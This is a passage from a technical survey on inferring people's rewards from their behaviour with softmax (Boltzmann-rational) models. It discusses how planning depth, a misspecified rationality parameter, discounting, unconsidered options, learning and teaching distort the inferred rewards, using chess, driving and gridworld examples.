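Other researchers predict moves without using a program's evaluations. Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a neural network trained to imitate human players at a given rating, and a follow-up in 2022 imitates individual players. This approach is a form of behavioural cloning. The networks can learn that weaker players often make one kind of mistake while hardly anyone makes another that is equally bad, but they don't explain why the first is more common.

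### More consistent or looking further ahead

An obvious explanation for such differences is that some mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a chess player has three moves. One is best, one loses a piece immediately, and one loses a piece five moves later. Both mistakes cost 3, so a softmax gives them the same probability. Now suppose that the player also follows a softmax with $\beta = 1$ but looks only two moves ahead. She considers the third move as good as the best one:

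| Move | Softmax with β = 1 | Looks two moves ahead, β = 1 | Softmax fitted to her choices, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 91% | 49% | 49% |
| Loses a piece immediately | 4.5% | 2.4% | 26% |
| Loses a piece five moves later | 4.5% | 49% | 26% |

An analyst who fits an ordinary softmax concludes that the player is careless, with a $\beta$ of 0.2, and expects her to give a piece away immediately in a quarter of such positions. She actually does so in about one in 40. If she learns to look five moves ahead, her fitted $\beta$ will rise to 1, although she is no more consistent than before. A $\beta$ that rises with rating could therefore reflect either greater consistency or deeper look-ahead. To separate the two, we have to compare mistakes that are equally bad but differ in how far ahead the player must look to notice them.

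Regan and Haworth's data contain a hint of this. When the program rated several moves exactly equal, people chose the first on its list significantly more often than the others. The program uses shallower searches to organise its deeper ones, so the first move on the list may be the one a shallower search had rated best. The slides mention depth of calculation as part of a fuller model.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model the depth of planning directly in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. They assume that a person runs a planning procedure for a limited number of steps and then acts on the result. The number of steps is unknown and may vary between decisions, so they infer a distribution over it for each group of people. This is practical when each step of planning builds on the last, because a single run then also gives the predictions for every smaller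 number of steps.

The researchers first simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze. Their own model predicted 44% of the agents' moves and recovered each agent's planning depth almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the agents followed that model. A softmax model predicted 20% of the moves, and its fitted $\beta$ did not differ significantly between the agents. The softmax result is more informative because it shows that $\beta$ can fail to reflect even a large difference in planning.

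For chess, they trained a network on about 6 million human moves, in a similar way to Maia, and combined it with a tree search that explores possible continuations. Then they used a smaller set of 75,000 moves to infer how much search best explains the play of people at different ratings:

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 42.1% |
| The same amount of search for everyone | 43.6% |
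| Search settings fitted to each rating group | 43.8% |
| Amount of search fitted to each rating group | 44.2% |

The inferred amount of search increased with the player's rating. It also increased with the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, as expected if it measures how much people think. But the gain in accuracy was small. The network alone accounts for most of the models' predictive accuracy, perhaps because it has learned the typical results of people's planning from their moves.

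In Jacob and colleagues' formula, a larger search also makes the final choice follow the estimated values more closely. A higher inferred budget can therefore mean that a player looks further ahead, chooses more consistently, or both, and the result does not show which. The chess experiments did not include a softmax with a fitted $\beta$. The third row of the table instead fits how strongly the search relies on the network's initial move probabilities.

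A similar pattern appeared in a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. The weakest pairs seemed to describe the colour literally, while stronger pairs sometimes also considered how the listener would interpret the words. But with pairs grouped by skill, a model that included this extra reasoning predicted the intended colour hardly better than one with a fitted $\beta$ (84.0% against 83.9%). With rounds grouped by difficulty, it was slightly less accurate (82.7% against 83.5%).

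In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues concluded more firmly, from a simpler board game, that people plan more deeply as they gain expertise. In chess, better players probably have a higher $\beta$ when we measure their moves against a strong program, at least partly because they search more deeply. This matters for predicting a particular mistake, because an analyst can use a player's $\beta$ to estimate how much she tends to lose per move, but not to tell that a trap five moves deep will catch her far more often than one she can see immediately.

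## What happens to inferred rewards when the expert is not a softmax chooser

An inferred reward depends on the rule the analyst assumes the expert follows. Researchers often assume a softmax with $\beta = 1$, although people repeat their mistakes, look only a few steps ahead and choose more consistently in some tasks than in others. The mildest error is assuming the right rule with the wrong $\beta$.

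### Too much trust in each choice

The analyst can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards from choices, so a wrong $\beta$ just stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards if they can take any size. A wrong $\beta$ does more damage when something else fixes the scale, such as a prior over rewards, or when the analyst combines two kinds of evidence that differ in reliability.

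Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that overtaking is worth 1 more to the driver than staying behind or 1 less. In fact it is worth 1 more and her true $\beta$ is 1, so she stays behind in 27% of encounters. Over three encounters, she has an 18% chance of staying behind at least twice. If she stays behind exactly twice, an analyst who assumes the correct $\beta$ gives the wrong reward a probability of 73%. An analyst who assumes $\beta = 5$ gives it 99.3%, and one who assumes $\beta = 0.2$ gives it 55%.

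Ghosal and colleagues prove this more generally. If the expert makes a choice worth $d$ less than the best one under her true reward, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\hat\beta d}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the assumed value of $\beta$. As $\hat\beta$ grows, the true reward becomes exponentially less likely, and the analyst becomes more confident in rewards that make the mistake look right.

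They also argue that a low $\hat\beta$ does little harm even if the expert is perfect, because her true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever $\hat\beta$ is. This is too strong, because doubling the reward gap between overtaking and staying behind makes a perfect driver's overtaking more probable than it is under her true reward. However, a perfect expert's choices are always at least as probable under her true reward as under one that makes her indifferent between her options.

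### Calibrating β on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by giving a person a known reward to pursue and finding the value that makes her choices most probable. When she chooses among options with known rewards, the best-fitting softmax has the same average reward as her choices. The fitted $\beta$ therefore measures how much reward she loses, whatever the cause, which suggests why it might help in inferring rewards even if her errors are systematic.

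The experiments used small grids where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The program received five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then five more for an unknown one. When the simulated person followed a softmax, estimating $\beta$ from the feedback on the known rewards worked almost as well as knowing its true value. The default value of 1 did much worse if the person was very inconsistent, whereas underestimating $\beta$ did comparatively little harm. The paper therefore recommends choosing a low value when $\beta$ can't be estimated accurately.

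The simulated people then had one of three biases. Some were short-sighted, some judged an experience mainly by its most intense moment, and some were optimists or pessimists who misjudged the chances of good outcomes. Each followed a softmax with $\beta = 1$ over the distorted values. For demonstrations, calibration improved the inferred rewards for the first two biases but not for optimism. Even where calibration helped, an analyst who knew the exact bias often did much better.

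One reason for the difference is that the best-fitting $\beta$ for a short-sighted person was nearly the same whichever reward she pursued, so a value from the calibration task also suited the next task. The best-fitting $\beta$ varied more for optimists. But a stable $\beta$ and a good fit were not enough to identify the reward. When the short-sighted person's discount factor was 0.1, a softmax described her behaviour almost perfectly, but so many rewards fitted equally well that the analyst could not tell which was hers.

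The value of $\beta$ also affects whether an analyst should ask for demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so each one reveals a lot if the person is consistent. If the person is very inconsistent, a demonstration is mostly noise, and a comparison between two well-chosen routes is more informative. A program that uses the same $\beta$ for both kinds of feedback may therefore request the less informative kind.

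Ghosal and colleagues checked these results with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. They fitted $\beta$ to four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. This improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting $\beta$ helped especially when the program chose which feedback to request.

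This study is limited by its small sample and by its use of rewards that the researchers assigned to participants. People may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goals, and a calibrated $\beta$ would then be wrong for the choices that matter.

### A β for each state or each answer

A driver may be consistent on the motorway and erratic in a crowded town centre. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) allows for this by replacing the constant $\beta$ with a function of the state. The probability of a route is then proportional to $\exp\left(\sum_s \beta(s) R(s)\right)$, where the sum is over the states along the route. With data from one person, the change adds nothing, because $\beta(s)R(s)$ is just another reward. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a reward and differ only in $\beta(s)$.

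Under this formula, a low $\beta$ in the town centre shrinks the penalties for everything that happens there. The model therefore makes the odd prediction that the driver will be more willing to go through the centre, not that she will choose badly once she arrives. A separate softmax for each action, with its own $\beta(s)$, would avoid this. Lerner recovered the weights of simulated agents in one toy example, but did not run the planned experiments on human data.

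*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a separate $\beta$ for each comparison in preference data. People's judgements are often biased in predictable ways. For example, many think it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. In the proposed method, a language model estimates the probability $D_i$ that such a bias influenced comparison $i$, and the comparison gets

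$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(m - D_i))},$$

where $m$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta_i$ falls around it. With $k = 10$ and $m = 0.5$, a comparison with $D_i = 0.2$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with $D_i = 0.8$ gets 0.05.

The researchers trained reward models on simulated labels, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. Let $\Delta$ be the fitted reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. For every label that favours the correct answer, three favour the other, so the log-likelihood is proportional to

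$$\log \sigma(\beta_c \Delta) + 3 \log \sigma(-\beta_b \Delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta_c$ and $\beta_b$ are the values for the two kinds of label. Its maximum has a positive $\Delta$ only if $\beta_c$ is more than three times $\beta_b$. No fixed $\beta$ can meet this condition.

In the experiments, language models trained with a fixed $\beta$ gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time on the larger of two datasets. The model trained with a variable $\beta$ gave it 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. The gain depended on the judge's accuracy. The improvement over a fixed $\beta$ was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four types that it recognised with less than 55% accuracy.

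So the method mainly transfers the judge's knowledge of which answers are biased. The experiments do not show how it would perform with real annotators, whose errors may be harder to recognise. People may also actually prefer some of the answers that a judge considers biased.

### Deviations that leave the best action on top

If the expert does not follow a softmax rule, changing $\beta$ cannot correct the model's form. Skalse and Abate derive conditions that limit how far an expert may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

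Every policy with positive probabilities is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, an analyst using the Boltzmann-rational model therefore infers a reward whose optimal action in each state is the expert's most frequent one. If that action is the best one, the inferred reward leads to optimal behaviour in the same environment, however strange the expert's other choices are. This condition holds for experts whose $\beta$ varies by state or who perceive optimal values with independent normal errors, but not for a chess player who usually falls into a trap many moves ahead.

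The ε-greedy driver overtakes the lorry 90% of the time, stays behind it 5% and stops in the lane 5%. An analyst who fits a softmax with $\beta = 1$ correctly infers that overtaking is best, by $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$, but also infers that stopping in the lane is exactly as good as staying behind. This does not matter while overtaking is available, but where overtaking is forbidden, a car using the inferred reward would have no reason to follow the lorry rather than stop in the lane.

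### Impatient drivers and unused gym memberships

An expert who discounts future rewards more heavily than the analyst assumes can fail the test. Suppose a café at the next exit is worth 1 to the driver, and a restaurant three exits later is worth 3. Her discount factor is 0.5 per exit, so the restaurant is now worth $3 \times 0.5^3 = 0.375$ to her. With $\beta = 1$, she stops at the café 65% of the time.

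An analyst who knows $\beta$ and the value of the café, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, concludes that the restaurant is worth 0.51. That value reproduces the expert's choices on this road exactly. But if the restaurant moved to one exit beyond the café, the expert would choose it 62% of the time, while the analyst would predict 37%.

An expert's behaviour may not fit any single discount factor. Behavioural evidence suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better than exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how this can make people change their minds. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits, worth 30, arrive one step after the exercise. With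 $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so the membership looks worth buying. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather go home.

A *naive* person does not foresee this and buys a membership that she will not use. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and does not buy one. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each.

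Suppose an analyst who assumes exponential discounting watches a naive person with $\beta = 1$. She buys the membership 73% of the time but exercises only 27% of the time once she is at the gym. Going home has a reward of zero and is the better option at the gym, so under the Boltzmann-rational model, what happens there cannot justify the purchase. Whatever the discount factor, the analyst must infer that buying has a reward of +1, as if she enjoyed the purchase itself.

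Skalse and Abate prove a limit that applies even when the analyst knows how the person discounts. Suppose we add a loss of 1 now and a gain of 2 one step later to one of the person's options. If she gives half weight to rewards one step away, the addition is worth nothing to her, so we cannot tell from her choice whether it is part of her true reward. At a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 0.8, which may change the best action. A similar ambiguity arises in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, whenever two forms of discounting weight the next step differently. For any reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour in a person who discounts one way but has different optimal policies under the other form of discounting. A machine that discounts exponentially therefore cannot learn what to do just by watching someone who discounts hyperbolically.

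### From small modelling errors to errors in the reward

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true to the assumed probabilities of the expert's actions.

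When actions are continuous, even a small departure from the assumed model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, it is possible to construct an expert who acts arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two permitted rewards.

The construction changes the expert's behaviour only at the recorded actions. Suppose the record contains a single speed, 103.27 km/h. The driver behaves as the analyst assumes, except that under one extreme reward, speeds in a tiny range around 103.27 are about a billion times more probable than in the assumed model. If she chooses a speed in this range 0.01% of the time under that reward, the divergence is only about 0.002. An analyst using the true model would select the extreme reward by maximum likelihood,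 because it makes the record about a billion times more probable. Without knowing about this difference, the analyst may select a very different reward. But the driver would almost never drive at a speed in that range, and Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

Their second result gives a guarantee if the log-probabilities are strongly concave in the reward weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

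Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the weights inferred with the true model $\pi^*$ and the assumed model $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve. Roughly, the condition means that an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises cannot become more attractive again as the weight rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. Because the bound applies to the squared distance, halving the guaranteed distance requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

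The café example meets the condition over the relevant range, with $c$ about 0.095. At the restaurant's true value, the divergence between the driver's choices and the analyst's model is 0.39, so the squared error can be at most 8.3. The actual squared error is 6.2, which is within this bound, yet the analyst still ranks the café above the restaurant. The analyst also could not have calculated the divergence in advance, because that requires knowing the true reward.

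Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound is very loose. The bound is 400 for discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, four actions, and rewards of at most 1.

Their experiments are more encouraging, because small errors in modelling the expert led to small errors in the inferred reward in every case tested. Some simulated experts moved around a grid and were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. Others played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning.

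The researchers also cloned a policy from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. As the researchers changed the assumed model in steps from a near-optimal player to the cloned policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. These conditions were favourable, because each task had only one unknown reward parameter and the assumed model moved straight towards the true one. Someone improving a model of a real person doesn't know which changes would bring it closer to the true one.

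### Separating aims from biases

An expert's biases and her reward cannot both be learned from the same record of her behaviour, according to impossibility theorems by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that Skalse and Abate describe. The theorems show that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

An explanation of behaviour in this setting consists of a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. At least three explanations fit a driver who usually overtakes:

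- She wants to overtake and plans well.
- She wants to avoid overtaking and plans perversely, so that she usually picks the worst action. For a single choice, this is a softmax with a negative $\beta$ and the reward reversed.
- She wants nothing and follows her policy by rote.

All three explanations give the same probability to everything she does, so more data cannot separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because the second differs from the first only by two changes of sign, which take almost no extra description. The third needs only a description of her policy. A full description of her true reward and planner already determines that policy, so the third can never be much more complex than the truth, and it may be much simpler if her real biases are complicated.

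The analyst needs more than the expert's behaviour to choose between these explanations. In the calibration used by Ghosal and colleagues, the analyst also knows the reward. If a person is told that points are good and then collects them, the analyst can rule out perverse planning.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Adding more tasks is not enough on its own, because a planner that minimizes reward, paired with reversed rewards, fits the demonstrations on all of them.

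Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021) found that a biased expert can reveal more about her reward than an optimal one if the analyst knows what her bias is. Suppose the café is worth 1 and the restaurant three exits beyond it is worth either 2 or 20. A driver with a discount factor of 0.9 who always takes the better option goes to the restaurant in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from her choice which value is correct. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 stops at the café if the restaurant is worth 2 and drives on if it is worth 20. But if she stopped, an analyst who wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0.9 would conclude that the restaurant is worth less than 1.4, which rules out both possible values.

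### Options she never considered

An analyst who is wrong about which options the expert considered can infer the wrong reward, even if the expert follows a softmax exactly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

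In the simulations, people crossed grids that contained lava. Each person picked the best of the routes she considered, and an observer inferred her reward with a softmax over the routes it assumed she had considered. The table shows how much reward the observer lost on average compared with an observer who knew which routes she had considered. A negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

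| Routes the observer assumed | Did the person consider the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of hers and others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, because the error was usually too small to change the best route. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst of the routes the observer considers.

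Suppose the driver knows only two mountain roads, which take 60 and 70 minutes, and the slower one is also more dangerous. She takes the 60-minute road. The observer doesn't know about the 70-minute road and assumes she rejected two quicker and safer routes through the valley. Her road is the slowest and most dangerous of the three the observer considers, so the observer infers that she likes slow, dangerous roads, when in fact she prefers quick, safe ones.

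Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err towards assuming the expert had too many options, because the assumed set is then less likely to omit the bad options she rejected. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant*. They want robots to compare a demonstration only with similar or simpler alternatives, and prove that underestimating a person's options has a better worst case than overestimating them.

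How large a set of options the analyst should assume depends on what the person can do. If she probably considered the best option, assuming a large set does little harm. If she is clumsy with a robot's controls and could not have produced a better movement, an analyst who assumes a large set will mistake her limitations for preferences. For a true softmax chooser, McFadden's sampling result is another reason to leave out doubtful options. Randomly omitting some of the options she rejected does not bias the weights estimated from a large record, but including one she never considered does, because the analyst reads her not choosing it as dislike.

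### Experts who are still learning

A novice's early choices depend on what she hasn't yet learned as well as on what she wants. Suppose a new driver overtakes in 30% of her first 50 encounters and in 73% of later ones, and that the later rate matches a true reward gap of 1 between overtaking and staying behind, at $\beta = 1$. An analyst who pools the first 100 encounters infers a gap of 0.06. Pooling the first 1,000 gives 0.89.

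*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can learn in such cases. The paper first considers a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. An observer can easily match this learner's performance. In a problem with one state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer need only assume that the learner's latest action is the best one, and the observer's total shortfall is then at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's.

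The size of a no-regret learner's preferences cannot always be inferred from her behaviour. If she takes the same action every time, her behaviour is equally consistent with a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, and with complete indifference. For any method of inference, there is a no-regret learner for whom the error in the inferred reward never shrinks.

Rewards are easier to infer if the learner follows a softmax over estimates that converge to the true values. The observer can then estimate the rewards by taking the logarithm of how often the learner has chosen each action and dividing by $\beta$. This requires knowing $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards. If the learner's total estimation error over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. As with GenPQR, the error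 bound also grows as the rarest action becomes less probable.

### Experts who teach

An expert who knows that someone is watching may act to inform the observer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2016, model such a teacher. She imagines an observer who assumes that she is just doing the task, with a softmax over $Q^*$, and who updates by Bayes' theorem. Her probability of demonstrating trajectory $j$ is then

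$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly she favours informative demonstrations.

Suppose the driver is going to the café and can start along either of two equally good streets. If she is simply trying to get there, she takes each street half the time. If she were going to the restaurant, she would take the first street 25% of the time and the second 5%. An observer who thinks the two destinations equally likely gives the café a probability of 67% after seeing her take the first street and 91% after the second. If she also wants to show where she is going and has an $\alpha$ of 5, she takes the second street 82% of the time.

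Ho and colleagues tested whether people choose more revealing actions when they are demonstrating a task than when they are just doing it. In one experiment, 59 participants moved to one of three goals on a grid, either for points or to show a partner where the reward was. For two of the goals, those showing a partner took the more revealing path on an average of 1.8 out of three trials, compared with 1.1 for those playing for points.

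In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid on which some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. People who were demonstrating the task visited a greater variety of safe tiles and often went back and forth over them. They returned to earlier positions 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for people who were just doing the task. A softmax over $Q^*$ fit the behaviour of those doing the task better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for those demonstrating it.

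Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' maximum-likelihood algorithm, which assumes that the expert is just doing the task. It learned the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing the task, even though their behaviour fitted its assumption less well. This was partly because the researchers allowed only the goal tile to have a positive reward. Without that restriction, the algorithm could have inferred from the teachers' loops that walking on the coloured tiles was rewarding.
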